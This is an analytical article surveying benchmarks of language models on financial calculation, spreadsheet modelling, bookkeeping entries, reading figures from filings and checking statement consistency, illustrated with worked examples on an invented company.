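By late 2026, the best models gain less from tools, and less of that gain comes from calculation. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 models on 321 questions from that year's Japanese accounting, tax and banking exams. Without tools, calculation errors were rare among all the models, and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.6%. With a terminal and web access, it scored 97.3%, while GLM 5.3 Flash, a weaker open-weight model, went from 57.7% to 87.6%. Much of the gain probably came from looking things up. The four models whose tool use the paper examined searched the web on 56% to 66% of the questions and ran calculations on only 9% to 28%.

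Choosing the right tool is a separate skill. In *FinTradeBench* (2026), six of seven models gave worse answers overall when they chose which exact tools to call than when a search system supplied the financial indicators.

### What is the company worth?

The line of code at the start of this section values the company by its future cash. In year 2 it had 5,518 of cash from operations and spent 3,700 on plant, which left 1,818. With 3% growth, next year's amount is 1,873. An investor who wants a 9% return would pay 1,873 ÷ 1.09 = 1,718 for it today. Each later year's cash is worth 1.03/1.09 times as much today as the year before's, and the endless series adds up to

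value = free cash flow × (1 + g) / (r − g)

where g is the growth rate and r the discount rate. At 9% the company is worth 31,209, and at 8% it is worth 37,451. One percentage point adds a fifth to the value, because it narrows the gap between the two rates from six points to five. Both answers are exact. The choice between them depends on how risky the business is, and no amount of calculation will decide that.

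The starting cash flow matters even more. The company's plant grew by 9% in year 2, far more than a business growing by 3% needs. If it had bought only enough to cover depreciation of 2,100 and expand its opening plant of 17,800 by 3%, capital spending would have been 2,634 and free cash flow 2,884. The company would then be worth 49,509 at the same 9% discount rate. An analyst has to decide whether year 2 was normal.

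The formula also works only if growth is lower than the discount rate. If someone enters 10% growth, the computer returns −199,980 without complaint.

The table shows what happens to the original value of 31,209 when the arithmetic is perfect and something else is wrong.

| Mistake | Value | Error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sign: adds capital spending instead of subtracting it | 158,242 | +407% |
| Input: starts from net income instead of cash from operations | 9,751 | −69% |
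| Range: the sum of operating cash flows stops one row early and misses payables | 25,029 | −20% |
| Period: uses year 2's cash flow as if it were year 3's | 30,300 | −3% |

A reader would probably question a value of 158,242, because it is almost three times the company's annual revenue, but nobody would notice anything odd about 30,300.

### How spreadsheet models break

Analysts usually build a valuation in a spreadsheet so that they can change an assumption and see the result. This works only if the cells contain formulas. A cell with a hard-coded 31,209 looks the same as one with the formula, but it will still show 31,209 after someone changes the discount rate to 8%.

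Agents often make the mistake of pasting numbers they calculated elsewhere into a workbook. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building complete financial workbooks, with tasks from modelling competitions and a training course. ChatGPT Pro and the Excel add-ins from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to make this mistake, although the numbers were usually right. Claude's web version did the same with a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, so a reviewer could not follow the logic.

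A faulty formula can also give a correct number. In another workbook, Claude had to add up four quarters of figures but set the range one quarter off. The quarters were so similar that the final answers still came out right, but they might not have with next year's data.

References between cells can also go wrong. If B1 holds an exchange rate and a price conversion reads =B5\*B1, copying it down a row turns it into =B6\*B2, because a spreadsheet shifts references as it copies them. Writing the reference as $B$1 prevents this. If someone deletes a sheet that a formula refers to, the cell shows an error. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports dozens of workbooks with an overall check that could read "OK" while some of the checks beneath it were broken. Grok 4.6, for example, wrote an overall check that counted cells containing "FAIL" but ignored cells containing errors.

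A circular reference is a formula that depends on its own result. Some are mistakes, but one arises legitimately in valuation. Analysts often value a company for its lenders and owners together, then subtract the debt. To do this, they discount the cash flow before interest at the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), which blends the returns that owners and lenders require. The invented company paid 436 of interest, or 327 after the tax it saved, so its cash flow before interest is 1,818 + 327 = 2,145. In this example, owners require 10% and lenders require 4% after tax. The weights in the WACC depend on the value of the owners' share, which is the number the analyst is trying to find.

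The usual solution is to start with a guess for the equity value and repeat the calculation until the figures settle. Starting with equity at its balance sheet value of 23,268 and debt of 8,000 gives a WACC of 8.46% and an equity value of 32,428. Putting that value back into the weights changes the WACC, which changes the equity value again. The figures settle at a WACC of 8.75% and equity of 30,419. Stopping after the first round overstates the equity by 6.6%. Poeltl and colleagues saw this step go wrong in an Excel workbook that GPT-5.6 Sol built.

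### Thorne's tests, from ChatGPT to FLARE

Simon Thorne, the Cardiff computer scientist, has tested whether models can write the formula in the first place. Thorne (2023), in *Experimenting with ChatGPT for Spreadsheet Formula Generation*, began with a problem that researchers have long used to study human spreadsheet errors. A contractor bids to build a garden wall 20 feet long, 6 feet tall and 2 feet thick. Two people work three eight-hour days at £5 an hour, plus a 20% bonus. Granite costs £5 per cubic foot, and the bid adds 30% for profit. The right answer is

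(240 × 5 + 2 × 3 × 8 × 5 × 1.2) × 1.3 = £1,934.40

ChatGPT, running GPT-4, left out the hours and the hourly wage and multiplied everything else together, which gives £11,232. Thorne then explained how to calculate the wages. ChatGPT got them right in a separate formula, but when he asked for a single formula, it again multiplied everything, now including the hours and the hourly wage, and the bid rose to £449,280. The formula needed a plus sign between materials and wages. Thorne puts much of the blame on missing brackets, but brackets don't change the result of a string of multiplications.

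He also tried logic puzzles. ChatGPT correctly ranked six children by height. In a harder puzzle it matched only one of five dogs to the right activity, and in the hardest it denied that two teams in a round-robin tournament had played each other. A third set of questions covered AND, OR and NOT, which spreadsheet conditions depend on. ChatGPT could recite the standard rules but gave wrong answers to both questions about combining them. When asked to "show that" AND and OR give the same output, which is false, it wrote a correct table of both and then argued that they match, contradicting the table. When asked whether they give the same output, it correctly said no. These experiments illustrate kinds of error, but they used one model and too few questions to estimate an error rate.

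*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) expanded the tests into a benchmark called FLARE (Formula Logic, Auditing, Reasoning and Evaluation). It spans five categories, which Public Accountant lists as auditing, spreadsheet logic, domain knowledge, deterministic logic and pure maths. Six of its nine tasks count towards the overall score. The models tested included versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Grok and DeepSeek, and each had to answer without any follow-up.

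| Task | Weight | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Bid for the wall | none | 16 models right |
| Cost a passenger balloon | none | 2 models within 0.1%, most within 0.5% |
| Find 12 planted errors in a profit and loss statement | none | Gemini 2.5 Pro 12, GPT-4.5 11, Copilot 4, GPT-4o mini 2 |
| Find and fix 4 planted errors in formulas about triangles | 1.5 | Best score 3 out of 8 |
| Calculate monthly interest by the "bank method" | 1.0 | 4 of 18 models right |
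| Reformat a list of names with one formula | 1.5 | 3 of 17 right |
| Write a rolling average | 1.0 | About half right |
| Calculate BiEntropy, a measure of disorder, for three strings of ones and zeros | 2.0 | 3 of 16 right on all three |
| Match five astronauts to their jobs from clues | 1.0 | None fully right |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a weighted average score of 0.667 out of 1. (Thorne's text gives 0.636, but his task scores and weights produce 0.667.) Thorne concludes that models can help with spreadsheets but need a human expert to check their work.

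Some of the marking is doubtful. Thorne first defines the bank method as 30-day months in a 360-day year, and later as the actual number of days divided by 360. In a 31-day month, the second definition gives 3.3% more interest. He marked five models wrong for dividing the annual rate by 12, which is what the first definition requires. For the rolling average, he rejected the ordinary practice of writing =AVERAGE(A1:C1) and dragging it across, because the formula can run past the end of the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro is listed as both right and wrong on that task. Counting its answer as wrong would lower its overall score to 0.542 and move it out of first place.

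Thorne told Public Accountant that he keeps his prompts out of his papers so that AI companies cannot train models on them. That is a real danger, but withholding prompts also stops readers from checking whether a question was ambiguous, as the one on bank interest may have been. However, the 2023 paper prints the wall task in full, and the 2025 paper links to an online folder of prompts and responses. Some of the 16 models that solved the wall task two years after it was printed may therefore have seen it before.

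### Building a whole model

FLARE mostly tests single formulas, and the models it evaluated are now well over a year old. The two MBABench studies test whether agents can build an entire workbook, which is what current agents are marketed to do. In the first study, the best score fell from 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks to 72.6 on tasks that a recent graduate could not do without help.

The second, from October 2026, has 101 new tasks. An agent receives the inputs, instructions and a list of questions, and has to design the spreadsheet model itself. To pass, a workbook must answer every question correctly and break very few of up to 125 other rules, such as a ban on hard-coded numbers in formulas. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Poeltl and colleagues report no human score for comparison, so this does not show how far agents are behind analysts.

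The pass rate covers both correctness and good practice. On correctness alone, the top agent got 59% of the tasks of medium or greater difficulty right, and 45% of the hardest. One wrong answer fails a whole task, so the share of correct individual figures must be higher. Poeltl and colleagues also looked for the main cause of each wrong result.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid the full monthly salary twice a month |
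| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Compared a profit that included other income with a budget that left it out |
| Failed delivery | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
| Faulty construction | 11% | Recorded a payroll tax payment as money coming in |
| No sense check | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product pass 100%, which made the market 50 times too large |

Misreading and poor judgement made up 85% of the Claude and GPT agents' failures. Stronger models made far fewer mistakes in building the workbook, but no fewer mistakes of these two kinds.

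One task asks for a ten-year financial model in which the three statements agree on each of 3,653 days, followed by a valuation and answers to 130 questions. When asked for the cash flow from share capital, seven agents gave the share capital balance of 933.6 million instead of the cash flow of 26.4 million. Claude Fable 5.1, in Anthropic's Cowork product, was the only agent to answer all 130 questions correctly. It failed the task anyway because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its financial model broke when key inputs changed substantially.

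### Entries that balance

Bookkeeping software is a stricter test than a spreadsheet because it can reject an entry. Beancount is a language for keeping accounts as plain text. Its compiler, the program that processes the text, rejects any entry whose amounts do not add up to zero. *Evaluating Financial Literacy of Large Language Models through Domain Specific Languages* (Figueroa, Grundmann and colleagues, 2025) gave five small open models the balance sheets of large German-listed companies. The models had to invent a transaction that would change a ratio, such as current assets divided by current liabilities, and write the Beancount entry for it.

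Experts checked 300 of the results and found that 8.33% of the entries were correct. Both the transaction and the entry were right in only seven cases (2.3%). Much of the low score is due to two models specialised for coding, which wrote no entries and kept replying that they were waiting for more input. The other three models got between 10% and 17% of their entries right.

Among the entries that passed the compiler, more were wrong (10.67% of all entries) than right. In one of the wrong entries, Llama 3 recorded the "sale" of long-term debt for €700, adding €700 to both cash and debt. The amounts balance, but the company has borrowed money, not sold anything. GPT-4o, tested as a checker on ten nonsensical transactions, missed the problem in all of them.

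Newer models have largely solved the numerical part. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tested leading models on writing journal entries for real transactions in digital currencies. In the best of three attempts, they got every quantity and 97.8% of the amounts right. But the best model produced an acceptable entry within three attempts for only 56.78% of the transactions. Most of the remaining errors were a wrong choice of account or a missing line. A balance test cannot detect a wrong account, and it misses omitted lines whenever they cancel out.

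## Finding the figures and working out the ratios

Exact arithmetic is not enough for analysing finished accounts either, because a model can divide correctly and still use the wrong figures. If an analyst gives a model the invented company's annual report and asks for the year 2 net margin, the model has to find net income and revenue, choose the formula and do the division, which gives 7.9%.

### Finding the right figure

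A model can take a figure from the wrong row or year, lose a minus sign, or misread the units.

| Error | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong row: takes gross profit as net income | Net margin 34.7% | 7.9% |
| Wrong year: divides by year 1 revenue | Net margin 8.8% | 7.9% |
| Wrong sign: adds the 790 rise in receivables | Cash from operations 7,098 | 5,518 |
| Wrong scale: reads thousands as millions | Revenue $53.9 billion | $53.9 million |

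Most analysts would recheck a net margin of 34.7%, but 8.8% looks normal. A scale error cancels out in a net margin if the model makes it in both figures, but it distorts a ratio when the two figures come from different places. For example, if the company had two million shares, its earnings per share would be $2.13, but a model that read thousands as millions would report $2,134.

Scale errors were common in a study of 5,000 annual reports that companies filed with the SEC between 2014 and 2023. Markelevich (2025), an accounting professor at Suffolk University, describes how he and his colleagues asked a language model for 26 accounting measures. They supplied the reports as plain text, as HTML (the format of web pages) and as XBRL, a machine-readable format in which companies tag each figure. The overall error rates below come from *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study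 Finds*, Lugo's news report on the study.

| Error rate | Text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Figures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Figures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| All figures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Scale errors only | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |
| All other errors (by subtraction) | 10.08% | 9.94% | 9.08% |

XBRL almost eliminated scale errors but barely changed the total number of other errors, so a model that reads XBRL still gets about one figure in eleven wrong. XBRL US, which published Markelevich's summary, promotes the format, but the drop in scale errors has a simple explanation. In a text or HTML filing, the model has to connect each figure to a note such as "in thousands" elsewhere in the table. XBRL requires companies to give the full amount, so the invented company's revenue would appear as 53,918,000.

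Lugo reports that the model made figures up less than 2% of the time when it was given the filing. More often it took a real figure from the wrong place, which is harder to notice. It made more errors with large companies that had complex accounts than with small ones. When the researchers repeated the test with a newer version of Google's Gemini, it made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML.

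Companies also give the same item different names, so a model may have to recognise a figure by its meaning. XBRL International's *Beyond the hype* describes a test of ten models on this task. The best, DeepSeek-V3, scored up to 72% at locating figures in documents, and GPT-4o scored 60%. No model matched more than 17% of the figures to the right concept in the American accounting list, which has over 10,000 entries. An analyst usually needs only a few dozen of those concepts, so matching figures to the full list is much harder than looking up revenue or inventory.

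Models also have trouble with charts and slides. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and test AI models, built 25 tasks from earnings reports, investor presentations and similar documents. In *AI can't read an investor deck*, Chauhan, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave three models each page as an image, and then the same information as text.

| Model, May 2026 | Text | Image |
|---|---:|---:|
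| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 56% |

One task asked for the dollar gap between two trend lines on a share price chart. All three models correctly answered $4.00 from the text. From the image, Claude read the wrong point and answered $2.00, while GPT-5.4 answered $4.30. Balter and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 could read a multiplication problem from an image almost perfectly, so the difficulty is probably choosing the right point on a crowded page rather than recognising digits.

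Chauhan and colleagues say misread images are the main cause of failure on the image tasks, but their totals leave room for doubt. GPT-5.4 failed 7 of the 25 tasks with text and 11 with images. If it failed the same seven tasks both times, images explain only four of the eleven failures. The difference of four is also imprecise because there were only 25 tasks.

Models have become much better at finding facts in ordinary filings. In 2023, Islam and colleagues published FinanceBench, a set of questions about the filings of American companies. GPT-4 Turbo with a search system then got wrong or declined to answer 81% of a 150-question sample. In May 2026, Wizwand's *Question Answering on FinanceBench N=150*, a page that collects published results, listed a top score of 98.7% for a system from Vectify AI. GPT-5-mini scored 94% when it received the right passages and 92% when it had to search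 for them. But the questions have been public for three years, so later models may have seen them in training.

Older tests give models only a short extract, and they no longer distinguish well between strong models. In *FINESSE-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 94.2% on TAT-QA, which mixes tables and text, and 80.3% on FinQA, which requires multi-step calculations. On FinQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 3.6 points more than the much older Sonnet 3.7.

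### Choosing the formula

Once the model has the right figures, it still has to know what to do with them. The invented company's return on equity in year 2 has two defensible values:

4,268 ÷ ((20,000 + 23,268) ÷ 2) = 19.7%

4,268 ÷ 23,268 = 18.3%

The first uses average equity, because the company earned its profit over the whole year. The second uses closing equity and is simpler. If an analyst compares this company's 18.3% on closing equity with a competitor's 19.0% on average equity, the competitor seems to do better when it actually does worse.

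A model can also calculate the wrong measure correctly. In year 2, revenue rose by 10.6%, but gross margin (gross profit divided by revenue) fell from 35.6% to 34.7%. If an analyst asks how gross margin changed and the model divides year 2 gross profit (18,731) by year 1 gross profit (17,326), it will report a rise of 8.1%, which is the growth in gross profit. The fall in margin can be stated as 0.8 percentage points or as 2.3% of the original margin. Subtracting the rounded margins gives 0.9 points instead of 0.8.

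The question "Did the company become more profitable?" is even harder to answer. Net margin rose from 7.6% to 7.9% although gross margin fell, because operating expenses grew by only 5.4%. The company made less gross profit on each dollar of sales but spent a smaller share of its revenue on running the business. A model that reports only one of these margins gives a true but incomplete answer.

Chauhan and colleagues saw such mistakes even when the models had every figure in text. Some answers gave a difference in dollars instead of the requested percentage change, and others swapped the numerator and denominator of a ratio.

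Two benchmarks measure how much the choice of formula matters by comparing results on the same questions with and without the formulas. *Towards Competent AI for Fundamental Analysis in Finance* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FinAR-Bench, which uses the 2023 accounts of 100 companies listed in Shanghai and scores extraction, calculation and reasoning separately. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinIndices, which draws on 829 listed companies and gives the model complete statements, often for several periods. The model must return either one value or a table of values, and a table counts as right only if every value is right.

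The models answered both tests from the prompt. The FinAR-Bench scores below allow a 1% error, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

| Test and model | Without formula | With formula | Share of failures removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FinAR-Bench, o1 | 79.8% | 98.0% | 90% |
| FinAR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 | 76.4% | 94.0% | 75% |
| FinIndices, one value, GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 77.3% | 42% |
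| FinIndices, one value, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.9% | 79.6% | 42% |
| FinIndices, table, GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 66.9% | 50% |
| FinIndices, table, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.2% | 70.7% | 53% |

FinIndices has harder questions, and its tables contain about eight values on average, so its lower scores do not mean that newer models are worse.

Tong and colleagues go too far in concluding that language models have not memorised the standard formulas, because they mark each answer against one textbook definition. A model that divides by closing equity when the textbook uses the average is marked wrong, but it may have memorised both versions. The best models of late 2026 also do very well in accounting exams. Sugiura and colleagues report that without tools, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra scored between 96% and 100% on every Japanese exam they tried except the one for tax accountants, where the best score was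 79.4%. The formula prompt therefore supplies some knowledge, but it also specifies which convention the analyst has in mind.

For some formulas, deciding which items to include is harder than the arithmetic. One FinIndices question asks for the capital invested in Fute Technology, a Chinese company, at the end of 2024. The formula adds equity and total liabilities, then subtracts the liabilities that bear no interest. The balance sheet doesn't mark which ones those are, so the model has to sort more than 30 items itself. In Chinese accounts, "notes payable" are usually a way of paying suppliers and bear no interest, although the name suggests a loan. The right answer is 1,154 million yuan. A model that counts the notes as debt but makes no arithmetic mistakes gets 1,369 million, which is 19% too high.

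### Matching the periods

Many of the remaining mistakes in FinIndices involve time. Quarterly reports often give totals since the start of the year, so an analyst who wants one quarter has to subtract the previous total. The invented company's sales for the first three quarters of year 2 were 12.9, 13.4 and 13.6 million dollars. Its nine-month report would show 39.9 million, and subtracting the six-month total of 26.3 million gives 13.6 million for the third quarter. A model that takes the figure in the latest column would give 39.9 million, almost three times the quarter's actual sales.

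Analysts also use the trailing twelve months, which are the latest four quarters regardless of where the financial year ends.

trailing twelve months = current year to date + last full year − same part of last year

Halfway through year 2, this gives 26.3 + 48.7 − 24.0 = 51.0 million dollars of sales, with each number coming from a different report. Tong and colleagues add irrelevant reports to some questions and leave necessary ones out of others. If a question asks for fourth-quarter cash flow and the nine-month report is missing, the right answer is that there isn't enough information. A model that instead takes the annual figures from the "current year" and "prior year" columns gets a growth rate for the wrong period.

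Ratios that combine two statements cause a related problem, because a balance sheet gives amounts on one day and an income statement covers a period. To find how long customers take to pay, an analyst can divide what they owe by sales and multiply by the number of days in the period. With closing receivables and fourth-quarter sales, that is 6,890 ÷ 14,000 × 90, or 44 days. Multiplying by 360, the number of days for annual sales, gives 177 days and makes a healthy company look as if it can't collect what it is owed.

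A model can also take the wrong comparison figure from a quarterly balance sheet, which usually compares the latest date with the start of the financial year, not with the same date a year earlier. Asked for a table of Tongdahai's annual growth rates, one model used the start-of-year figure and reported that net assets had fallen by 3.25%. The correct fall was 4.22%, which the model could not calculate without another report.

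### Doing the sum

FinAR-Bench separates calculation from extraction most clearly. Given the statements as text, GPT-4o extracted 98.4% of the requested figures correctly and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 extracted all of them. Given PDF pages, they extracted about 94% and 96% correctly, respectively. This is an easier test than searching a full annual report, because the researchers had already picked out the pages with the three statements.

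Scores for the ratios were far lower, but they depended heavily on how the answers were marked. Wu and colleagues asked the models for 32 ratios at a time, to four decimal places, and gave them no formulas in the main test.

| Allowed error | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 34.4% | 35.3% |
| 1% | 63.7% | 79.8% |
| 5% | 75.2% | 90.6% |
| 10% | 80.9% | 92.6% |

The invented company's net margin is 0.0792 to four decimal places. A model that answers 0.0791 fails the strictest test, which requires every digit to match, although the difference wouldn't change anyone's decision. Most of the wrong answers from o1, a reasoning model, were this close. On that test, o1 scored barely higher than GPT-4o, but it scored 16 points higher when errors of up to 1% were allowed, so its advantage was mostly in avoiding larger errors.

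For *FinMaster*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a simulator that generates transactions and statements for five types of company, so they knew every correct answer. Some of the errors they found were small. In one task, o3-mini had to divide a loss of 1,342,040.76 by average assets of 14,043,024.825. It wrote −9.55%, but the result rounds to −9.56%. In another, it correctly calculated a cash balance of 5,082,632.85 but gave its final answer as 5,072,632.85. A calculator would not have prevented this copying error. Other failures began before any calculation, such as when o3-mini counted interest as part of the revenue from the main business.

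*FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to look up figures by putting them all in the question. Its 290 question templates are short Python programs covering 58 topics, from compound interest to cryptocurrency. Each program fills in random numbers and computes every step as well as the answer. Most problems need two to four steps. The researchers gave 26 models up to 2,900 questions. The models had to write out their steps without using tools, and answers within 5% counted as correct. GPT-5 reached the right final answer 82.0% of the time and the older GPT-4.1 84.7%.

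Experts also checked 200 of GPT-5-mini's answers by hand. *A model can land the right financial answer and botch every step* (2026), from MBZUAI, the university that led the work, reports that 80.5% were fully correct. Most of the errors in the rest were wrong calculations or misapplied financial concepts, and none were invented figures. Finance-Qwen, a small model specially trained in finance, made errors on 90% of the same questions and invented figures in some of its answers.

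Xie and colleagues also score how well the written steps match the reference solution, and GPT-5 got only 66.6 out of 100 on the combined measure. A step earns full credit only if its wording closely resembles the reference, so a correct solution in different words loses points, and the score can't be read as the share of steps that were correct. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 29.0% of the final answers right, compared with 84.3% for its sister model DeepSeek-V3.1. This is probably because the researchers limited answers to 4,096 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily use up before it reaches a conclusion.

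The 5% tolerance is generous for accounts. Xie and colleagues justify it by the thresholds auditors use to decide whether an error matters, often 5% to 10% of earnings. But they apply the tolerance to each number separately. The misread cost of sales described earlier was 600 too high, which would pass as an error of 1.7%. Yet 600 is 14% of net income, well above an auditor's threshold.

### Several ratios, years and companies

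A real analysis needs many of these results at once, and accuracy falls as the number grows. In *FinMaster*, the leading models correctly found a value in the statements from its definition 96% of the time. Models calculated a single ratio correctly 58% of the time, and correctly answered 37% of questions that needed several. In FinAR-Bench, even the best models lost five to ten points on ratios when asked for 32 items instead of one. Part of any such fall occurs because the probabilities of getting each result right multiply, as with the chains of steps discussed earlier.

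Tong and colleagues propose a further cause, that producing a table uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning, so it takes shortcuts it would avoid in a single question. Their overall scores do not support this. With the formula supplied, GPT-5.5 got 77.3% of the single values right. If each value in an eight-value table were as difficult as a single value and the errors were independent, it would complete only about 13% of the tables without a mistake, but it completed 66.9%. The values in the tables must have been easier, or tended to be right or wrong together. The researchers also compare individual ratios inside and outside tables, but the examples come from different companies, so the accounts may explain the difference.

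Experts checked and corrected the FinIndices test questions behind these scores, but they did not check a separate set of tables. GPT-5.5 scored only 22.8% with formulas on that set, which suggests that many answers in its automatically generated answer key are wrong.

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons across years and companies with 7,500 questions on SEC filings from 43 companies. Many questions ask for an explanation as well as a number. The researchers supplied the relevant passages, and GPT-5 could also search the web. Three language models, including GPT-5 itself, marked the answers. An answer that contained no mistakes but left out something important counted as partly right.

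| Question covers | GPT-5 fully right | GPT-5 partly right | GPT-5 wrong | Human experts fully right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One filing | 43.0% | 41.4% | 15.4% | 92.4% |
| One company over several years | 43.5% | 31.6% | 23.7% | 85.9% |
| Several companies | 43.6% | 27.3% | 28.6% | 82.7% |

Most of the 17 models gave far fewer fully correct answers when they had to compare years or companies. GPT-5 did not, but it gave more wrong answers and fewer partly correct ones. A manager who looks only at the share of correct answers would miss this change, which matters because a wrong comparison is more dangerous than an incomplete one.

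Arithmetic plays a small part in the failures that *Fin-RATE* describes. In one case, a model found the right percentages for two years, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year. In another, a model attributed one company's financing to a different company. Across all the models, 35.4% of the errors on questions about several years came from misunderstanding the question. Models often summarised each year separately when the question was about the trend.

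Poor search made the results much worse. When GPT-5 received five passages from a search system instead of the right ones, its best scores were 26.2% on single filings, 18.8% across years and 10.8% across companies. For 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the search missed at least one company. The 92% score on FinanceBench was higher partly because those questions are simpler and partly because that system let the model direct its own search.

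### How much of the failure is arithmetic?

The main cause of o1's errors depends first on how exact a figure has to be. Out of every 100 ratios in FinAR-Bench, o1 got about 35 exactly right. Another 44 or 45 were within 1%, most of them probably with slips in the last digits. Supplying the formulas corrected about 18 more, which left two. By this count, small numerical errors made up 69% of o1's failures under exact match, and formulas 28%. With a 1% tolerance, formulas account for nine failures in ten. These shares are approximate because some formula errors also change a ratio by less than 1%, such as using closing instead of average equity when equity barely moved.

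Giving GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, the formula removed 42% of its failures on single values in FinIndices. Tong and colleagues trace other failures of large models to the wrong period, the wrong line item or a mismatch between a balance and a flow. They describe misplaced decimal points as a weakness of smaller models, one of which wrote −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16. They chose these cases as examples and did not count how often each kind of error occurs, so their work does not show exactly what share of failures comes from arithmetic.

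Two other studies counted the causes of errors. In the workbooks that Poeltl and colleagues examined, misread instructions and poor professional judgement caused 72% of the wrong results. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, classified failures on its own test of analyst work and found that in 57% of them the model had adopted a wrong interpretation early on. GPT-5.5 scored highest on a single attempt in that test, but Claude Opus 5 repeated its correct answers more reliably.

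The share of failures caused by arithmetic has therefore probably fallen since 2024. Arithmetic then caused most failures on ratios that had to be exact, but now seems to cause a small minority when the model can reason at length or run code. Reading errors and accounting choices make up most of the rest. This is a judgement from different tests, since none of these studies sorted the errors of old and new models on the same questions. *FinChain* is a partial exception because GPT-5-mini still made calculation errors in 2025 on problems that did not require reading figures from a statement, though it is a small model and had no calculator.

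An analyst can prevent many of the remaining errors by making the request more precise. "What is the return on equity?" doesn't specify the period or the denominator. The analyst could instead write "Divide year 2 net income by the average of opening and closing equity, and list the three figures you used", which specifies both and makes it possible to check the figures (4,268, 20,000 and 23,268) against the financial statements.

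## Checking that the statements agree with one another

Comparing an answer with the financial statements helps only if the statements are right. Suppose the invented company's year 2 balance sheet misprints receivables of 6,890 as 6,980. The four asset lines then add up to 36,618, but the stated total is 36,528.

The difference is 90, which is divisible by 9. Accountants have long treated this as a sign of two swapped digits. Swapping neighbouring digits a and b turns 10a + b into 10b + a, which changes the number by 9 × (b − a), or ten times that if the digits are the hundreds and tens. A difference of 90 therefore suggests a line whose hundreds and tens digits differ by one. Since the total of the lines is too high, its hundreds digit should be the larger one. Receivables of 6,980 fit this pattern, while cash of 4,518, inventory of 5,720 and plant of 19,400 don't.

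The test can mislead, because one in nine whole numbers is divisible by 9. The cash flow statement confirms the misprint, since it shows receivables rising by 790, while the balance sheet implies 880.

To verify accounts, a model has to identify which equalities should hold, calculate both sides of each, and interpret any difference. Interpreting differences is difficult because many are harmless. If the company reported in whole millions of dollars, its income statement would show gross profit of 19, operating expenses of 13, interest of 0 and tax of 1. That leaves 5, but the statement would give net income as 4 because of rounding. A difference can also come from a line the statement omits. Without the inventory line, the listed assets would fall 5,720 short of the total.

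### Planted errors in 43 companies' accounts

Panda's benchmark, FinVerBench, uses the annual accounts of 43 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each test case is either a clean set of statements or a copy with one figure changed by 0.5% to 25%. The model has to classify the statements as consistent or inconsistent. The examples below apply the four kinds of error to the invented company.

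| Kind of error | Example | Cases in the model test |
|---|---|---:|
| Arithmetic | Inventory becomes 5,834, but total assets stay at 36,528 | 16 |
| Cross-statement | Net income is 4,481 on the income statement and 4,268 on the cash flow statement | 24 |
| Year-over-year | Year 1 closing cash is 3,200, but year 2 opening cash is 3,232 | 15 |
| Magnitude | Any visible figure changes by a set percentage | 7 |

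Fourteen models, working without tools, completed a test with these 62 errors and 43 clean sets of statements. The prompt gave them a checklist of equalities and told them to ignore small rounding differences. Panda also wrote an ordinary program that tests 15 equalities.

| System | Errors caught | False alarms on clean statements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
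| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary program | 51.6% | 0% |

Seven models, including GPT-5.5, flagged every set of statements as wrong. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. Panda read the explanations for GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 described real differences with a harmless cause. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 correctly added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged a conflict with current assets of $35.0 billion. A calculator would not have prevented this false alarm, because the remaining $16.8 billion was in items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified statement left out.

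The prompt partly caused the false alarms. Its checklist included checking whether cash, receivables and inventory add up to total current assets, and for many large companies they don't. Panda acknowledges this and has written a second prompt that warns about missing lines, but has not compared the models on it. GPT-5.5 might therefore raise far fewer false alarms with complete accounts or a better checklist. But the prompt doesn't fully explain the false alarms, because Claude Sonnet 4 accepted all 43 clean statements with the same checklist. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none of them, so users can't assume that a new version of a model will be as well calibrated as the old one.

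The size of the error made little difference:

| Size of error | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Ordinary program |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 1% | 100% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 1–5% | 100% | 87.5% | 43.8% |
| 5–20% | 100% | 93.3% | 53.3% |
| Over 20% | 100% | 93.3% | 46.7% |

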